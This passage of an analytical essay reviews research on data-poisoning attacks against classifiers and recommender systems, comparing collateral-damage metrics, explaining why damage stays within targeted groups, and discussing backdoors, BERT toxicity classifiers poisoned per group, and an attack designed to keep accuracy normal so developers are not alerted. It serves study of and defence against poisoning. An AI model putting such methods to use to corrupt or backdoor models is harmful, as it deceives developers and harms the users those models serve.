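| Automobile | 0.88 |
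| Ship | 0.22 |
| Horse | 0.11 |
| Bird | −0.41 |
| Frog | −0.47 |
| Airplane | −7.07 |

Weighting the nine other classes equally gives an average loss of 0.46 points, which is very low collateral damage by the usual measure. But the average size of the change, whether gain or loss, is 2.2 points, and deer lost more than ten times the 0.46-point average. Airplanes account for most of the difference between the two averages. The attack taught the model to answer "airplane" more readily, so it probably also recognised more real airplanes. Excluding airplanes, the average loss across the other eight classes is 1.4 points.

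Some of the smaller changes could be noise. With about 900 test images per class and an error rate of 20%, chance alone might make two clean models differ by 1.5 points on a class. The changes for deer and airplanes are much larger than that, while those for ships, horses, birds and frogs are much smaller.

Zhao and Lao also tried mislabelling only pictures of trucks. This lowered accuracy on trucks by only 8.01 points and changed accuracy on every other class by about three points or less. A cruder attack, nominally aimed at trucks, mislabelled pictures from all classes and lowered accuracy by 18.42 points on trucks and 32.65 points on deer.

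These attacks used far more poison than the 2021 cluster attacks. Zhao and Lao poisoned half the training set, which they write as α = 0.5. The cluster attacks define α differently, and at α = 1 the average attack on the small CIFAR-10 network added about 121 images to 25,000, or 0.5%. The poison in the truck attack also included altered images of the other nine classes with correct labels, which helped to preserve accuracy on those classes. So the 51% and 0.46% for trucks can't show whether a class is easier or harder to isolate than a cluster.

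### A loss of precision instead of accuracy

*(A)iSpy* reports some of the lowest collateral figures, but for a different kind of attack. Rahaman and colleagues assume the attacker has hidden a malicious component in the software that trains or runs the model. This component can change labels or answers as they pass through the computer, which someone who only contributes training data can't do. The researchers divided each dataset into 40 clusters and tried to make the model give one chosen wrong label to every member of a cluster.

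In one version of the attack, the component changes labels during training, which corrupts the trained model itself. Across nine combinations of dataset and network, the attack success rate ranged from 96.2% to 100%, and the reported collateral damage from 0.3% to 0.7%.

Rahaman and colleagues define collateral damage as the fall in precision outside the target group, but they discuss their results as if they had measured accuracy. Precision for a class is the fraction of inputs given that label that belong to the class. Suppose there are 100 cars outside the target group, and the clean model labels 90 of them "car" and labels nothing else "car". If the poisoned model labels only 70 of them "car" and still labels nothing else "car", its accuracy on cars is 20 points lower, but both models have 100% precision for cars.

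The 20 missed cars lower the precision of whichever classes they are assigned to. The effect on the overall figure depends on the sizes of those classes and on how the researchers average across them, which their definition doesn't specify. They may have calculated accuracy and called it precision. Until that is clear, their 0.7% and the 2.9% for the large face classifier can't be treated as measures of the same quantity.

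Attack success rate isn't quite the same as target damage either. It counts only inputs that receive the attacker's chosen label, so it misses other errors the attack causes. It also includes inputs to which the clean model already gave a different wrong label, although these don't raise the error rate.

The reported losses are about as large as the random variation from retraining. In another experiment in the same paper, the accuracy of clean networks had a standard deviation of 0.1 to 0.5 points over three runs, so any one of the nine collateral figures could be due to chance. But all nine are losses. If gains and losses were equally likely, that would happen about once in 500 times, so there was probably some real harm outside the target clusters.

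Another version of the attack leaves the trained model unchanged and alters its answers when it is in use. The reported collateral damage was between 0.4% and 0.6%. A likely cause is that the malicious component misclassified some outside inputs as members of the target group. Retraining noise should not contribute, because the same trained model can classify the test data with and without interference.

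### Unwanted recommendations

In a recommender system, people outside the target group may see an item they were not meant to see, even though no label is wrong. Yan, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Spattack*, studied systems that suggest films or games. Users' devices do part of the training and send their updates to a central server, so an attacker who controls a few accounts can send harmful updates. The attacker aims to promote an item to one group, such as a health supplement to older people, while hiding it from everyone else.

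The researchers defined the target group as users who had interacted with every item on a short list. They measured exposure, the fraction of users with the promoted item among their top recommendations, excluding anyone who had already interacted with that item. On all three datasets, the item reached the top five for every target user and for 3.8% to 6.3% of other users. It reached the top ten for 12% to 58% of other users.

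The smallest dataset has film ratings from 943 people, and only seven of them were in the target group. The promoted item appeared in the top five for all seven and for about 59 others, and in the top ten for about 359 others (calculated figures). As in the cluster attacks on classifiers, most of the affected cases were outside the group. Two of the older attacks that Yan and colleagues tried on this dataset left exposure at zero for everyone, so few if any of these users would have seen the item without the attack.

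The quality of the recommendations barely changed. To measure it, the researchers held back one film that each user had watched and checked whether it appeared in that user's top ten. The success rate fell from 8.48% to 8.17%, or from 80 users to 77. A promoted film takes only one of the ten places, so it usually doesn't affect whether the held-back film appears. Measuring collateral damage by recommendation quality would therefore show three users worse off, while measuring it by exposure shows hundreds of people receiving a recommendation that the attacker had planted.

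Yan and colleagues rate attacks with a single number, the average of target users' exposure and the fraction of other users who did not see the item. Their attack scores 96.85% on the smallest dataset for the top five recommendations. The average gives seven target users the same weight as more than 900 others. If every user counted equally, the attack would have had the desired result for about 94% of users, but an attack that did nothing would have scored over 99%. A combined score reflects how much the attacker values each group, so it can't be used to estimate total harm.

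### Which figures are comparable?

| Study | What the attacker controls | Target | What the outside figure measures | Reported range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues | Added training examples | One of 100 clusters | Rise in error rate, averaged over five attacks | −0.29 to 2.9 points |
| Zhao and Lao | Half the training images | One of ten classes | Fall in accuracy for each other class | −7.07 to 5.27 points |
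| Rahaman and colleagues | Software that trains or runs the model | One of 40 clusters | Fall in precision | 0.3% to 0.7% |
| Yan and colleagues | A few user accounts | Users with certain past choices | Share of other users with the item in their top five | 3.8% to 6.3% |

Only the 2021 results and the truck attack results are reported in the same unit. A fair comparison between them would use the truck attack's average of 0.46 points, because its range describes single classes, while the 2021 range describes averages over all the other clusters. An exposure of 6.3% is not necessarily worse than a rise of 2.9 points in the error rate, because an unwanted film suggestion and a wrong label are different harms.

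Comparisons within a study are safer. The same researchers measured the small and large face classifiers on the same photographs with the same definition. The difference between 0.3% and 2.9% is therefore meaningful even though neither figure has an error bar, and it is too large to be explained by the estimated retraining noise.

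## Why does the damage stay inside some groups and spread from others?

Damage tends to stay inside a group if the model can distinguish the group's members from other inputs. Photographs of people over 60 often show grey hair and wrinkles, so a network can learn to label such faces "woman" without changing its answers for younger ones. People born on a Tuesday look no different from anyone else, so mislabelling their photographs scatters mistakes among all kinds of faces. A few mistakes will have little effect, because correctly labelled faces of every kind outnumber them. If the attacker adds enough to change the model's answers, the errors will also affect people born on other days.

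For this reason, Jagielski and colleagues advise an attacker to choose a group that is separable from the rest of the data. They say the wrong labels cause the target damage, and a well-chosen filter function keeps the collateral damage low.

### Clusters from the model's own features

Separability depends on the model as well as the data. Two photographs can have very different pixel values and still have similar features in a network's last layer. Jagielski and colleagues tested how much this matters by clustering CIFAR-10 images at different depths of their small network, then attacking the clusters found at each depth. The table shows the average target damage.

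| Features used for clustering | Five worst-hit clusters | Ten worst-hit clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Raw input | 18.7% | 15.7% |
| Layer 1 | 29.0% | 25.7% |
| Layer 2 | 31.3% | 27.0% |
| Layer 3 | 30.5% | 28.3% |
| Layer 4 (last) | 32.7% | 29.7% |

The paper describes both columns as rising steadily, although the first dips at layer 3. Five clusters contain only about 240 test images, so differences of one or two points between layers mean little. The 14-point rise from raw input to the last layer is probably real, and most of it appears at the first layer. The experiment therefore shows that wrong labels have more effect on groups whose members have similar features. But Jagielski and colleagues don't give the collateral damage for each layer, so we can't tell whether the damage also spreads less from those groups.

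An attacker who doesn't know the victim's network has to use another network's features. When the victim was VGG-16, the large CIFAR-10 network, and the clusters came from ResNet-50, target damage stayed at about 16% as the amount of poison, α, rose from 0.5 to 2. Collateral damage was at most 2%. With VGG-16's own features, target damage rose from 29.4% to 62.7% over the same range. One plausible explanation is that images ResNet-50 places close together are partly scattered among other images in VGG-16, so the wrong labels affect only some of them.

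Attacks on clusters also did more damage to their targets than attacks on groups defined by annotations when the attacker used enough poison. At α = 2, average target damage on the five worst-hit groups of faces was 33.5% for clusters and 19.2% for combinations of age and race. The corresponding figures for the census records were 36.7% and 19.5%. At α = 1, the two methods did about equal damage on faces. A network trained to predict gender need not give people of the same age and race similar features, even though age and race are often visible in a photograph.

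Jagielski and colleagues found a similar pattern with Witches' Brew, an existing targeted attack that alters training images to make a model misclassify a fixed list of pictures. They tested it on lists of 30 CIFAR-10 images, each list from a single class. The attack succeeded on an average of 13.4% of the images when all 30 came from one cluster, and on 7.2% when they picked the images at random. It is apparently easier to make a model misclassify a group of images when their features are similar.

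### A mathematical model in which damage cannot spread

Jagielski and colleagues also analyse a simplified version of a mathematical model that Vitaly Feldman introduced in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019). The data consist of k non-overlapping groups, and each input has one of two labels. The learner (the training algorithm) can see which group an input belongs to and chooses one label for the whole group. It is locally dependent if its choice for a group depends only on the training labels in that group.

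Collateral damage is then zero by construction, because poisoned points in one group can change the label the learner chooses for that group but not for any other. The mathematical model therefore assumes that damage stays local rather than explaining why, and experiments would have to show whether real learners behave the same way.

Even here, the attacker's filter function has to match one of the learner's groups for the damage to stay inside the target. Suppose the training data contain 100 groups of 100 correctly labelled points, and the learner chooses the most common label in each group. An attacker who targets exactly one group can add 101 wrong labels and change the answer for all its members, with no collateral damage. An attacker whose filter selects half of one group and half of another needs 101 wrong labels in each, or 202 in total. Adding fewer than 100 to each group has no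 effect. Once both groups change, the model also misclassifies the two untargeted halves. If the test data have the same make-up, that is 100 errors among 9,900 points outside the target, or collateral damage of about 1%.

Feldman explains why learners would rely on so few labels. Many kinds of input are rare, and a dataset may contain only one example of each. If the learner ignores that example's label, it will probably misclassify the next input of the same kind, because no other training example shows the right answer. Feldman proves that in his model a learner's expected error is at least the best achievable error plus a penalty for each distinct training input whose label it fails to fit. The penalty is that input's expected frequency in future data. These penalties are significant when rare kinds of input together make up a substantial part of the data, as they seem to in many real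 datasets. A learner that memorises rare examples is then more accurate on clean data, but it also learns an attacker's wrong labels.

### How many wrong labels are enough?

Jagielski and colleagues prove that, in their model, some attacks are impossible to defend against. For any dataset of n points from k groups, some attack of at most n/k points reduces the probability that a locally dependent learner that minimises training errors returns its original classifier to below one half.

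The attack targets the group with the fewest training points, which has at most n/k. For every point in that group, the attacker adds a copy with the opposite label. The group then contains equal numbers of both labels, and the learner can't distinguish the original points from the copies. A learner that broke ties with a fair coin would keep its original answer half the time, but one more wrong label would give the attacker a majority. The theorem covers only automatic defences, so it doesn't rule out a defence in which people check the data.

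When the groups differ in size, the attacker may need far fewer than n/k points. If the smallest group makes up a share γ of the population, a sample of n points contains γn of its members on average. Jagielski and colleagues show that fewer than 2γn poisoned points are enough with high probability, because a sample rarely contains twice as many members as expected. In their example, with 1,000 training points from five groups and a smallest group of 1%, the n/k bound is 200 poisoned points and the 2γn bound is 20.

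They use the bound 1 − exp(−γn/2) to put the probability that 20 is enough at 99.3% or higher. The bound contains a small error, since the standard inequality divides by 3 instead of 2 and guarantees only 96.4%. The conclusion still holds, because an exact calculation gives more than 99.8%.

Gupta and colleagues prove a similar theorem for an attacker who changes existing labels instead of adding points. Their theorem applies to any group, not just the smallest. For a group with share γ, an attack that flips 2γn labels succeeds with probability at least 1 − exp(−9γn/5).

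In the proof, the learner assigns one label to the whole group. It minimises the number of training errors, so it chooses the more common label. An attacker who flips more than half the group's labels therefore changes the answer for every member.

The upper bound of 2γn flips is much larger than the attacker usually needs. With 10,000 training points and γ = 1%, the group has 100 training points on average, and 51 flips are enough to win the vote if all its labels are correct. The theorem allows for 200 flips because the group's size varies from one random sample to another. That many flips would be enough for any group of fewer than 400 points, and the probability that this group has more than 400 is negligible. An attacker who could count the group's training points would flip just over half of them.

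### Real learners are only partly local

Under a majority vote, no member of the group changes until wrong labels outnumber right ones, and then every member changes at once. In the 2021 experiments, this threshold is just above α = 1 if the original labels are correct. The CIFAR-10 results show a much more gradual change.

| Poisoning rate | Majority vote | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|---|
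| α = 0.5 | No damage | 16.3% | 29.4% |
| α = 1 | Tie | 32.7% | 61.6% |
| α = 2 | Whole group wrong | 48.0% | 62.7% |

The networks' figures are average target damage on the five worst-hit clusters. At α = 0.5, right labels outnumbered wrong ones two to one, yet the large network lost 29.4 points of accuracy. A wrong label may most affect the inputs nearest to it, so the poison can change predictions in parts of a cluster before it changes them throughout. At α = 2, wrong labels outnumbered right ones two to one, but many group members were still classified correctly. Jagielski and colleagues found that no group they attacked fell to zero accuracy even at this rate, and they accept that real learners may not treat each group as a unit when making decisions.

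The evidence of local behaviour is better for rare inputs. Feldman describes later experiments with Chiyuan Zhang on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on two collections of photographs, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They looked for training images whose removal sharply lowers accuracy on a particular test image but barely changes accuracy on the rest of the test set. They found many such pairs of training and test images, and the two images in a pair usually looked alike and were unusual for their class. A locally dependent learner would produce this pattern, but the pattern concerns single atypical images, and a group of thousands of ordinary inputs may behave differently.

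Gupta and colleagues relax the assumption of perfect locality with a number, δ. A learner is δ-local if, for every training point, the probability that a trained model gives it a particular label is within δ of the average of that probability over the point's whole group. With δ = 0.05 and a group average of 70%, each point's probability must lie between 65% and 75%. They prove the theorem only for δ = 0, but they expect learners with a small δ to be vulnerable in much the same way.

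A small δ doesn't guarantee low collateral damage either. It means that the learner treats members of the same group alike, but poison in one group could still affect another. The majority vote rules this out in the proven case. In a real network with a small but positive δ, poison in one group could change the network's answers across that whole group and a neighbouring one.

### Larger models and smaller groups

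Gupta and colleagues reasoned that larger models memorise more, so the damage should be more likely to stay inside the poisoned group. They tested this in 1,626 poisoning experiments on census records, internet comments and celebrity photographs, with groups defined by attributes such as education, topic or hair colour. They defined α as the number of flipped labels in the group divided by the number left unchanged, so α = 2 means two thirds of the labels are wrong.

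At α = 2, average target damage was 89% higher in the largest model than in the smallest on the census records, 45% higher on the comments and 22% higher on the photographs. The effect depended strongly on group size. The next table gives average target damage at α = 2 for four language models that classify comments as toxic or non-toxic, from smallest to largest.

| Model | Groups under 200 comments | 200 to 5,000 | Over 5,000 |
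|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Tiny | 1.2% | 27.2% | 83.7% |
| BERT Small | 4.3% | 51.5% | 82.1% |
| BERT Medium | 12.8% | 61.3% | 82.7% |
| DistilBERT | 8.4% | 57.9% | 82.9% |

Model size made the most difference for medium-sized groups. The attack on one such group, 314 non-toxic comments about Buddhists, caused target damage of 2% in BERT Tiny and 82% in BERT Medium. All four models did about equally badly on the largest groups.

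The results for small groups are hard to reconcile with the majority-vote model. Two thirds of the labels in these groups were wrong, so a locally dependent learner would have misclassified every member, but damage was slight in all four models. Target damage was also low in the photographs, at 6% to 12% in groups of fewer than 500. Gupta and colleagues conclude that such attacks on small groups defined by attributes are infeasible, because the model doesn't extend the wrong labels to the whole group. For example, at α = 2, the attacker relabels as non-toxic 84 of the 126 toxic comments about atheists, while thousands of toxic comments on other subjects keep their correct labels. Unless the model treats toxic comments about atheists as a separate kind of input, the correct labels will outweigh the wrong ones.

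Small size alone probably isn't the obstacle. The five worst-hit CIFAR-10 clusters in the 2021 study had only about 121 training images each, and at α = 2 the small network lost 48 points of accuracy on them. These clusters may differ from the comment groups because they came from the network's own features. But each also made up a larger share of its dataset, 0.5% versus less than 0.1% for the smallest comment groups, so we can't determine the cause from these two studies.

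The type of data mattered too. For groups of about 3% of the training set, target damage to the largest model reached 80% on the census records but only about 25% on the photographs. Gupta and colleagues suggest this is because a census record states a person's education and sex directly, while a network has to infer age or hair colour from pixels. This fits the idea of separability, although the tasks and networks also differed between the two datasets.

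These results all concern target damage. The study's main text doesn't report accuracy outside the attacked group, so its support for low collateral damage is indirect. This matters most for the largest groups. The group of non-toxic comments about women has 31,282 members, and at α = 2 the attacker changes about 20,900 labels, nearly 8% of the training set, which could easily affect other comments.

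Direct evidence on model size is mixed. Rahaman and colleagues report negligible collateral damage on a large image network, ViT-Base, but their attacker controls the training software. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that larger models learn boundaries more specific to each group. That would explain why larger models show greater damage to the target group, but not the paper's own results on faces, where the large classifier lost 2.9 points outside the target group and the small one lost 0.3. Larger models may fit wrong labels better without keeping the damage inside the target group any better.

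### Groups at the edge and in the middle

How far damage spreads also depends on where a group sits in the data, which is easiest to see in two dimensions. In the illustrated essay *Poisoning Attacks and Subpopulation Susceptibility*, Rose, Suya and Evans show attacks on linear classifiers, which separate two-dimensional data with a straight line. They divided artificial datasets into 16 clusters and treated the points of one class in each cluster as a possible target. They then counted how many poisoned points the attacker had to add before the model misclassified at least half the target group.

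In one dataset with well-separated classes, a group at the edge of its class was easy to attack because the model's dividing line could tilt to put that group on the wrong side while leaving most other points on the same side as before. A group in the middle of the class needed more than 800 poisoned points, compared with about 2,000 points in the clean training set. A line that cuts off the middle also cuts off many surrounding points, whose correct labels pull it back towards its original position during training. An attack that would cause more collateral damage therefore needs more poison to overcome those labels.

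To measure this effect, the researchers compare two models on the clean training data. One is the clean model. The other is the attacker's target model, the one the attacker would like the victim to end up with. The loss is the quantity that training minimises, and for these classifiers it is large for points on the wrong side of the line and zero for points well inside the right side. The measure is

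loss difference = L(target model; D) − L(clean model; D)

where L is the total loss and D is the clean training data. If the attacker can find a target model that misclassifies the group with only a small loss difference, the model's answers for the group can change almost independently of its answers for other data.

The choice of target model can matter a great deal. In one example from *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, the attacker needed 87 poisoned points with a low-loss target model and 647 with a higher-loss one, for the same group and success threshold. The second attack wasted points on unneeded changes outside the group.

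Rose and colleagues tested four possible predictors of how many poisoned points an attack needs: the loss difference, the group's size, and the clean model's accuracy and loss on the group. Only the loss difference correlated strongly with that number, both in 12,317 attacks on artificial data and in 2,736 on census records. The lack of a strong correlation with size doesn't necessarily contradict Gupta and colleagues, because they gave larger groups proportionally more poison and measured the damage, while Rose and colleagues fixed the damage at half the group and counted the poisoned points needed.

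In the census data, the attack on divorced craft and repair workers needed 281 poisoned points, while the attack on people who had never married needed 1,490. Both groups included only people who earned $50,000 or less, and the clean model classified all of them correctly. The second group is probably much larger, which may explain part of the difference. But there was also a large difference between two groups of similar size, 1.3% and 1.1% of the training data, whose descriptions differed only in relationship status. Perfect accuracy on a group is therefore a poor guide to how easy the group is to attack.

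In some cases, the difference seemed to depend on how many people with the same attributes as the group earned over $50,000. Attacks tended to be easier when more of them did, because their correct labels already moved the model towards the prediction the attacker wanted. Even so, groups with similar proportions of high earners could differ widely in how much poison an attack needed.

The loss difference is only a proxy for collateral damage, for three reasons. It covers the whole training set, including the target group, so a large target group can raise it without any harm to outsiders. It can also rise without new errors, because a point can move closer to the decision boundary and add to the loss while still being classified correctly. Finally, it is calculated for the model the attacker is aiming for, but collateral damage is measured on the model the victim trains.

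Rose and colleagues acknowledge that these results may not hold for more complex models such as neural networks, whose boundaries can curve around a group in the middle.

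## If accuracy elsewhere is unchanged, is the decision boundary unchanged too?

No, a successful subpopulation attack has to change the decision boundary somewhere, even if accuracy elsewhere is unchanged. The decision boundary is the surface in input space where a classifier's predicted label changes. Suppose the clean model labels a photograph of a 70-year-old man "man" and the poisoned model labels the same photograph "woman". The photograph is the same point in input space for both models, but it lies on the "man" side of one boundary and the "woman" side of the other, so the two boundaries can't be identical.

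If training changes every layer of a network, the features of the man's photograph may move across a last-layer boundary that stays exactly where it was. The man still gets the wrong label, and the boundary in pixel space has still moved relative to his photograph.

The decision boundary can therefore be "unchanged" only in regions away from the target group, or in a picture too coarse to show the change. Even for those other regions, low collateral damage is weak evidence, because accuracy depends only on how the model labels the test points, and the boundary can move without changing those labels.

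### What the test points miss

A classifier might take a single number and label it "woman" above a threshold and "man" below it. Suppose the test data contain men at 1, 2 and 3 and women at 7, 8 and 9. A clean model with its threshold at 5 classifies all six correctly, and so does a poisoned model with its threshold at 3.1. Collateral damage is zero, yet the two models assign opposite labels to every input between 3.1 and 5. The man at 3 is two units from the clean model's boundary but only 0.1 units from the poisoned model's, so a slight change to his photograph could give him the wrong label.

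Testing more inputs puts a tighter limit on how often two models could disagree. If they give the same label to all of 9,900 random test inputs outside the target group, a researcher can be 95% confident that they disagree on no more than about 0.03% of such inputs. Zero collateral damage doesn't justify this conclusion, because new errors and corrections can cancel in the accuracy total. The limit also applies only to inputs that resemble the test data. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, so 10,000 test photographs leave nearly all possible images unexamined.

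### Backdoors change places that natural data don't reach

A backdoor attacker exploits these unexamined regions. In an example from *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025), the attacker adds a small watermark to ordinary spam. The region of input space containing watermarked spam exists before anyone sends such a message, but ordinary validation data contain no points there.

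The accuracy figures in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) fit this account. Across several classifiers of handwritten digits and clothing, backdoors succeeded on 96.7% to 100% of triggered inputs. Accuracy on clean digits changed by at most 1.15 percentage points. The largest drop on clean clothing images was 3.3 points, in a linear classifier at the highest poisoning rate, 20%.

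However, the boundary around natural images may change. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Model X-ray*, mapped it using only clean images. They picked three, such as a frog, a ship and a dog, and considered the plane that passes through all three in input space. Each point on the plane is a combination of the three images. They laid a grid over the plane, extending well beyond the images, and coloured each grid point according to the label the model gave it.

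In a clean model, the labels "frog", "ship" and "dog" covered much of the map. In models with any of seven backdoors, those areas shrank, and the attacker's chosen label, such as "airplane", filled much of the space around them, even though none of the three images carried a trigger. Su and colleagues suggest that a backdoor creates a shortcut to the attacker's label, so a smaller change is enough to push a clean image across the boundary. Much of each map lies far from any real photograph, so some of these boundary changes may never affect a user. The maps still show that a model can classify natural images normally while its boundary around them has changed a great deal.

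### Straight lines and flexible curves

How far a decision boundary moves, and where, depends on the shapes the model can produce. A straight boundary that tilts around a fixed point moves more at greater distances from that point. If it moves one unit at a target group five units away, it moves two units at a distance of ten. A linear model therefore can't make a small adjustment only around one group, whereas a neural network can.

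Gupta and colleagues illustrated the difference with artificial two-dimensional data containing two classes, each made up of several small clusters. They flipped two thirds of the labels in one cluster (α = 2) and trained six models of increasing size. To find each model's boundary, they used the model to classify a fine mesh of points across the plane. They drew the poisoned model's boundary over a map of the clean model's predictions.

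Logistic regression, the simplest model, has a straight decision boundary, which barely moved because correctly labelled points in nearby clusters held it in place. The boundary of a two-layer network with 300 nodes bent to fit the poisoned cluster.

The flexible network's boundary can therefore shift more locally with less effect elsewhere. The logistic regression model's boundary stayed nearly still because the poison had little effect on anything, including the target, while the network's boundary changed because the attack worked. Collateral damage could be close to zero in both cases, so it doesn't measure how far the boundary moved.

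The smaller effect elsewhere is an inference from the pictures, because Gupta and colleagues measured only target damage. It won't hold for every flexible model, since the large face classifier had 2.9 points of collateral damage. But other researchers also connect flexibility with preserved accuracy. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) says that attacks meant to lower overall accuracy have mostly worked on simple models, because a more expressive model can memorise the poisoned points and still classify clean data well. *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (2020) compares the poisoned network's boundary to a gerrymandered electoral district, which is drawn around chosen voters. The network draws an irregular boundary around particular images and still behaves normally on validation data.

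### Drawing a boundary in 57 dimensions

A mesh of points is practical in two dimensions but not in many. In *Poisoning Attacks and Subpopulation Susceptibility*, Rose, Suya and Evans attacked census records with 57 dimensions. A mesh with only two values in each dimension would need more than 10^17 points, so they drew an approximate map in three steps instead.

1. They used a method called Isomap to place the records on a flat page. Isomap links each record to its nearest neighbours, measures distances along the links, and arranges the records so that distances on the page match these as closely as possible.
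2. They picked sample points all over the page, including in the gaps between records. For each one, a second learned map worked approximately backwards and produced a 57-dimensional record that would land near that point.
3. They ran the classifier on these new records and coloured the page according to its answers.

Repeating the third step as the attacker adds poison produces an animation. The target group was people who had never married and earned $50,000 or less. On a map of the whole dataset, the area with the attacker's label slowly grew, but it was hard to see how much the answers changed for the target group. The change was much easier to see when the researchers made a new map from the target group alone.

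A likely reason is that a map of everyone uses its two dimensions for the largest differences in the whole population, so members of the target group may appear among other people even if the classifier treats them differently. A map of the group alone can use both dimensions for differences between its members. A reader who saw only the first map might conclude that the attack had barely affected the group, although by the end the model misclassified at least half of it.

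Rose and colleagues warn that any two-dimensional map of such data involves compromises. Their classifier is linear, so its real boundary is flat, but it need not look straight on the page. The new records may also describe impossible people, such as someone partly married and partly divorced. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) adds that projections of this kind can put different inputs on the same spot and misrepresent distances in the data.

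A flat slice through the data, like the planes in *Model X-ray*, preserves distances. But each slice of a CIFAR-10 network's input space covers only two of the 3,072 dimensions, so it can easily miss a change around one cluster. With either kind of map, a boundary that looks unchanged is poor evidence that the attack changed nothing.

### The same accuracy with a closer boundary

A poisoning attack can also move the boundary closer to test points throughout the data without crossing many of them. *Deferred Poisoning* (He, Tian and colleagues, AAAI 2026) describes an attack designed to do this. The paper points out that many earlier attacks cause a gap between training and validation accuracy, which can alert a developer. The new attack is meant to keep both figures normal while making the model fragile in use. It alters training images too slightly for a person to notice and keeps the correct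 labels.

The attack works through the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the input changes. At an image where the slope is zero, a small change of size h raises the loss by about ½ × curvature × h². For h = 0.1, a curvature of 2 raises the loss by 0.01, while a curvature of 200 raises it by 1, which may be enough to change the label. The loss on the unaltered image is the same in both cases, so a test on clean images shows no difference.

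To measure fragility, He and colleagues used DeepFool, a program that searches for the smallest change to an image that changes the model's label for it. They divided the size of that change by the size of the image and averaged the result over the validation data. A lower figure means the boundary is closer to the images.

| Data | Network | Accuracy, clean → poisoned | Smallest change (% of image size), clean → poisoned |
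|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet | DenseNet121 | 74% → 73% | 0.24 → 0.08 |
| TinyImageNet | ResNet18 | 72% → 72% | 0.28 → 0.09 |
| TinyImageNet | ResNet50 | 73% → 72% | 0.23 → 0.07 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 89% → 75% | 1.19 → 0.32 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | 81% → 76% | 1.24 → 0.39 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet50 | 78% → 73% | 1.21 → 0.45 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | VGG16 | 95% → 88% | 5.39 → 1.10 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | ResNet18 | 94% → 89% | 2.57 → 1.24 |
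| SVHN (house numbers) | ResNet50 | 92% → 88% | 2.48 → 1.16 |

On TinyImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, accuracy fell by at most one point, while the decision boundary moved about three times closer to the images. This is good evidence that the boundary can change a lot while accuracy barely changes. However, the size of the measured change depends on the method used to search for the boundary. With PGD, another standard method, the distance to the boundary for ResNet18 on the same photographs fell only from 0.50 to 0.42.

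He et al. describe accuracy as almost the same for clean and poisoned models throughout, but this is true only of the TinyImageNet model. The other six lost 4 to 14 percentage points. A developer who knew what accuracy to expect would probably notice a fall from 89% to 75%, even if training and validation accuracy still matched.

The same problem affects the random-noise experiment on CIFAR-10. One common kind of noise lowered the clean VGG16's accuracy from 89% to 80% and the poisoned one's from 75% to 45%. The poisoned network was clearly more fragile, but it was also much less accurate on clean images. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a poisoned model with normal accuracy would fail under ordinary noise.

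This attack has no target group, so it is weak evidence of how subpopulation attacks usually behave. But He and colleagues also measured five backdoored versions of VGG16. The DeepFool figure fell from 1.19 to between 0.64 and 1.01, which means the boundary was closer to clean images in all five. This agrees with the shrinking areas in *Model X-ray*, though He and colleagues conclude that backdoors do not make a model more vulnerable. Accuracy also fell by 2 to 6 points in these models, so poorer training may explain some of the drop in the DeepFool figure.

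### Stricter tests

Researchers can use several tests stricter than accuracy to check whether an attack changed the rest of a model.

| Test | What the researcher compares | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy outside the target group | Error rates | Errors and corrections that cancel, and changes between test points |
| Prediction disagreement | The two models' labels for each input | Changes between test points, and effects smaller than retraining noise |
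| Distance to the boundary | The smallest change that alters each label | Changes in more distant regions |
| Robustness to small changes | Accuracy after adding noise | Weaknesses that the chosen noise rarely reaches |
| Similarity of parameters | The numbers that training sets inside each model | Different labels from nearly identical parameters |

Prediction disagreement is the measure closest to collateral damage. Each net new error requires at least one changed prediction, so disagreement outside the target group is at least as large as the collateral damage there.

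Retraining noise affects this test too. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) found that retrained networks differed most often on images that a model misclassified, but also on some that it classified correctly. A researcher therefore needs to check whether a clean and a poisoned model disagree more than two clean models do.

That comparison must use the same test inputs, because disagreement also depends on which inputs are in the test set. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) measured how often retrained models changed their answers on three different train/test splits of each dataset. For one method on one dataset, the rate varied by 5.6 percentage points across splits. Differences between two training methods on the same test data varied less, by up to 3.9 points.

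Models retrained on the same data disagree on some inputs, and this disagreement can easily hide a small effect of poison. A more sensitive approach is to train ten clean and ten poisoned models and look for inputs that all the clean models label one way and all the poisoned models label another. Retraining noise would almost never produce that pattern. This takes more computing, but it also identifies the affected inputs, so the researcher can check whether they belong to one neighbouring cluster.

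Distance to the boundary can reveal shifts in it before a network's label for any test image changes. Paiton and colleagues measured this distance for 100 CIFAR-10 test images that their networks classified correctly. For each image, they searched for the smallest change that altered a network's label, then for the smallest such change at right angles to the first, and continued in this way for 50 directions. In an ordinarily trained network, the changes were too small to notice by eye in roughly the first 50 directions, so the boundary can be close to a correctly classified image in many directions.

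Paiton and colleagues also found that the training method affected the distance and curvature of the boundary much more than the network's design or test accuracy. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to fool it, moved the boundary further away and made it flatter. These networks were not poisoned, but the result supports the view that accuracy is a poor guide to a boundary's shape. The curvature measurements were also consistent across random seeds, so averages like these may be less affected by retraining noise than individual predictions are. However, an average over all test images could hide a change near one cluster.

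Finding a tiny change that crosses the decision boundary proves that the boundary is close, but a search that finds only larger changes may have missed a smaller one. The measured distance is therefore an upper limit. If it falls after poisoning, the researcher should also check whether the search simply worked better on the poisoned model.

Similar parameters can't establish that two models make the same predictions, because a small change to the parameters can alter the label of any input near the decision boundary. Networks with very different parameters can also give identical answers, since swapping two hidden units along with their connections leaves the output unchanged. Parameter similarity may still matter to someone who inspects the parameters for signs of an attack.

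### A definition that requires identical predictions

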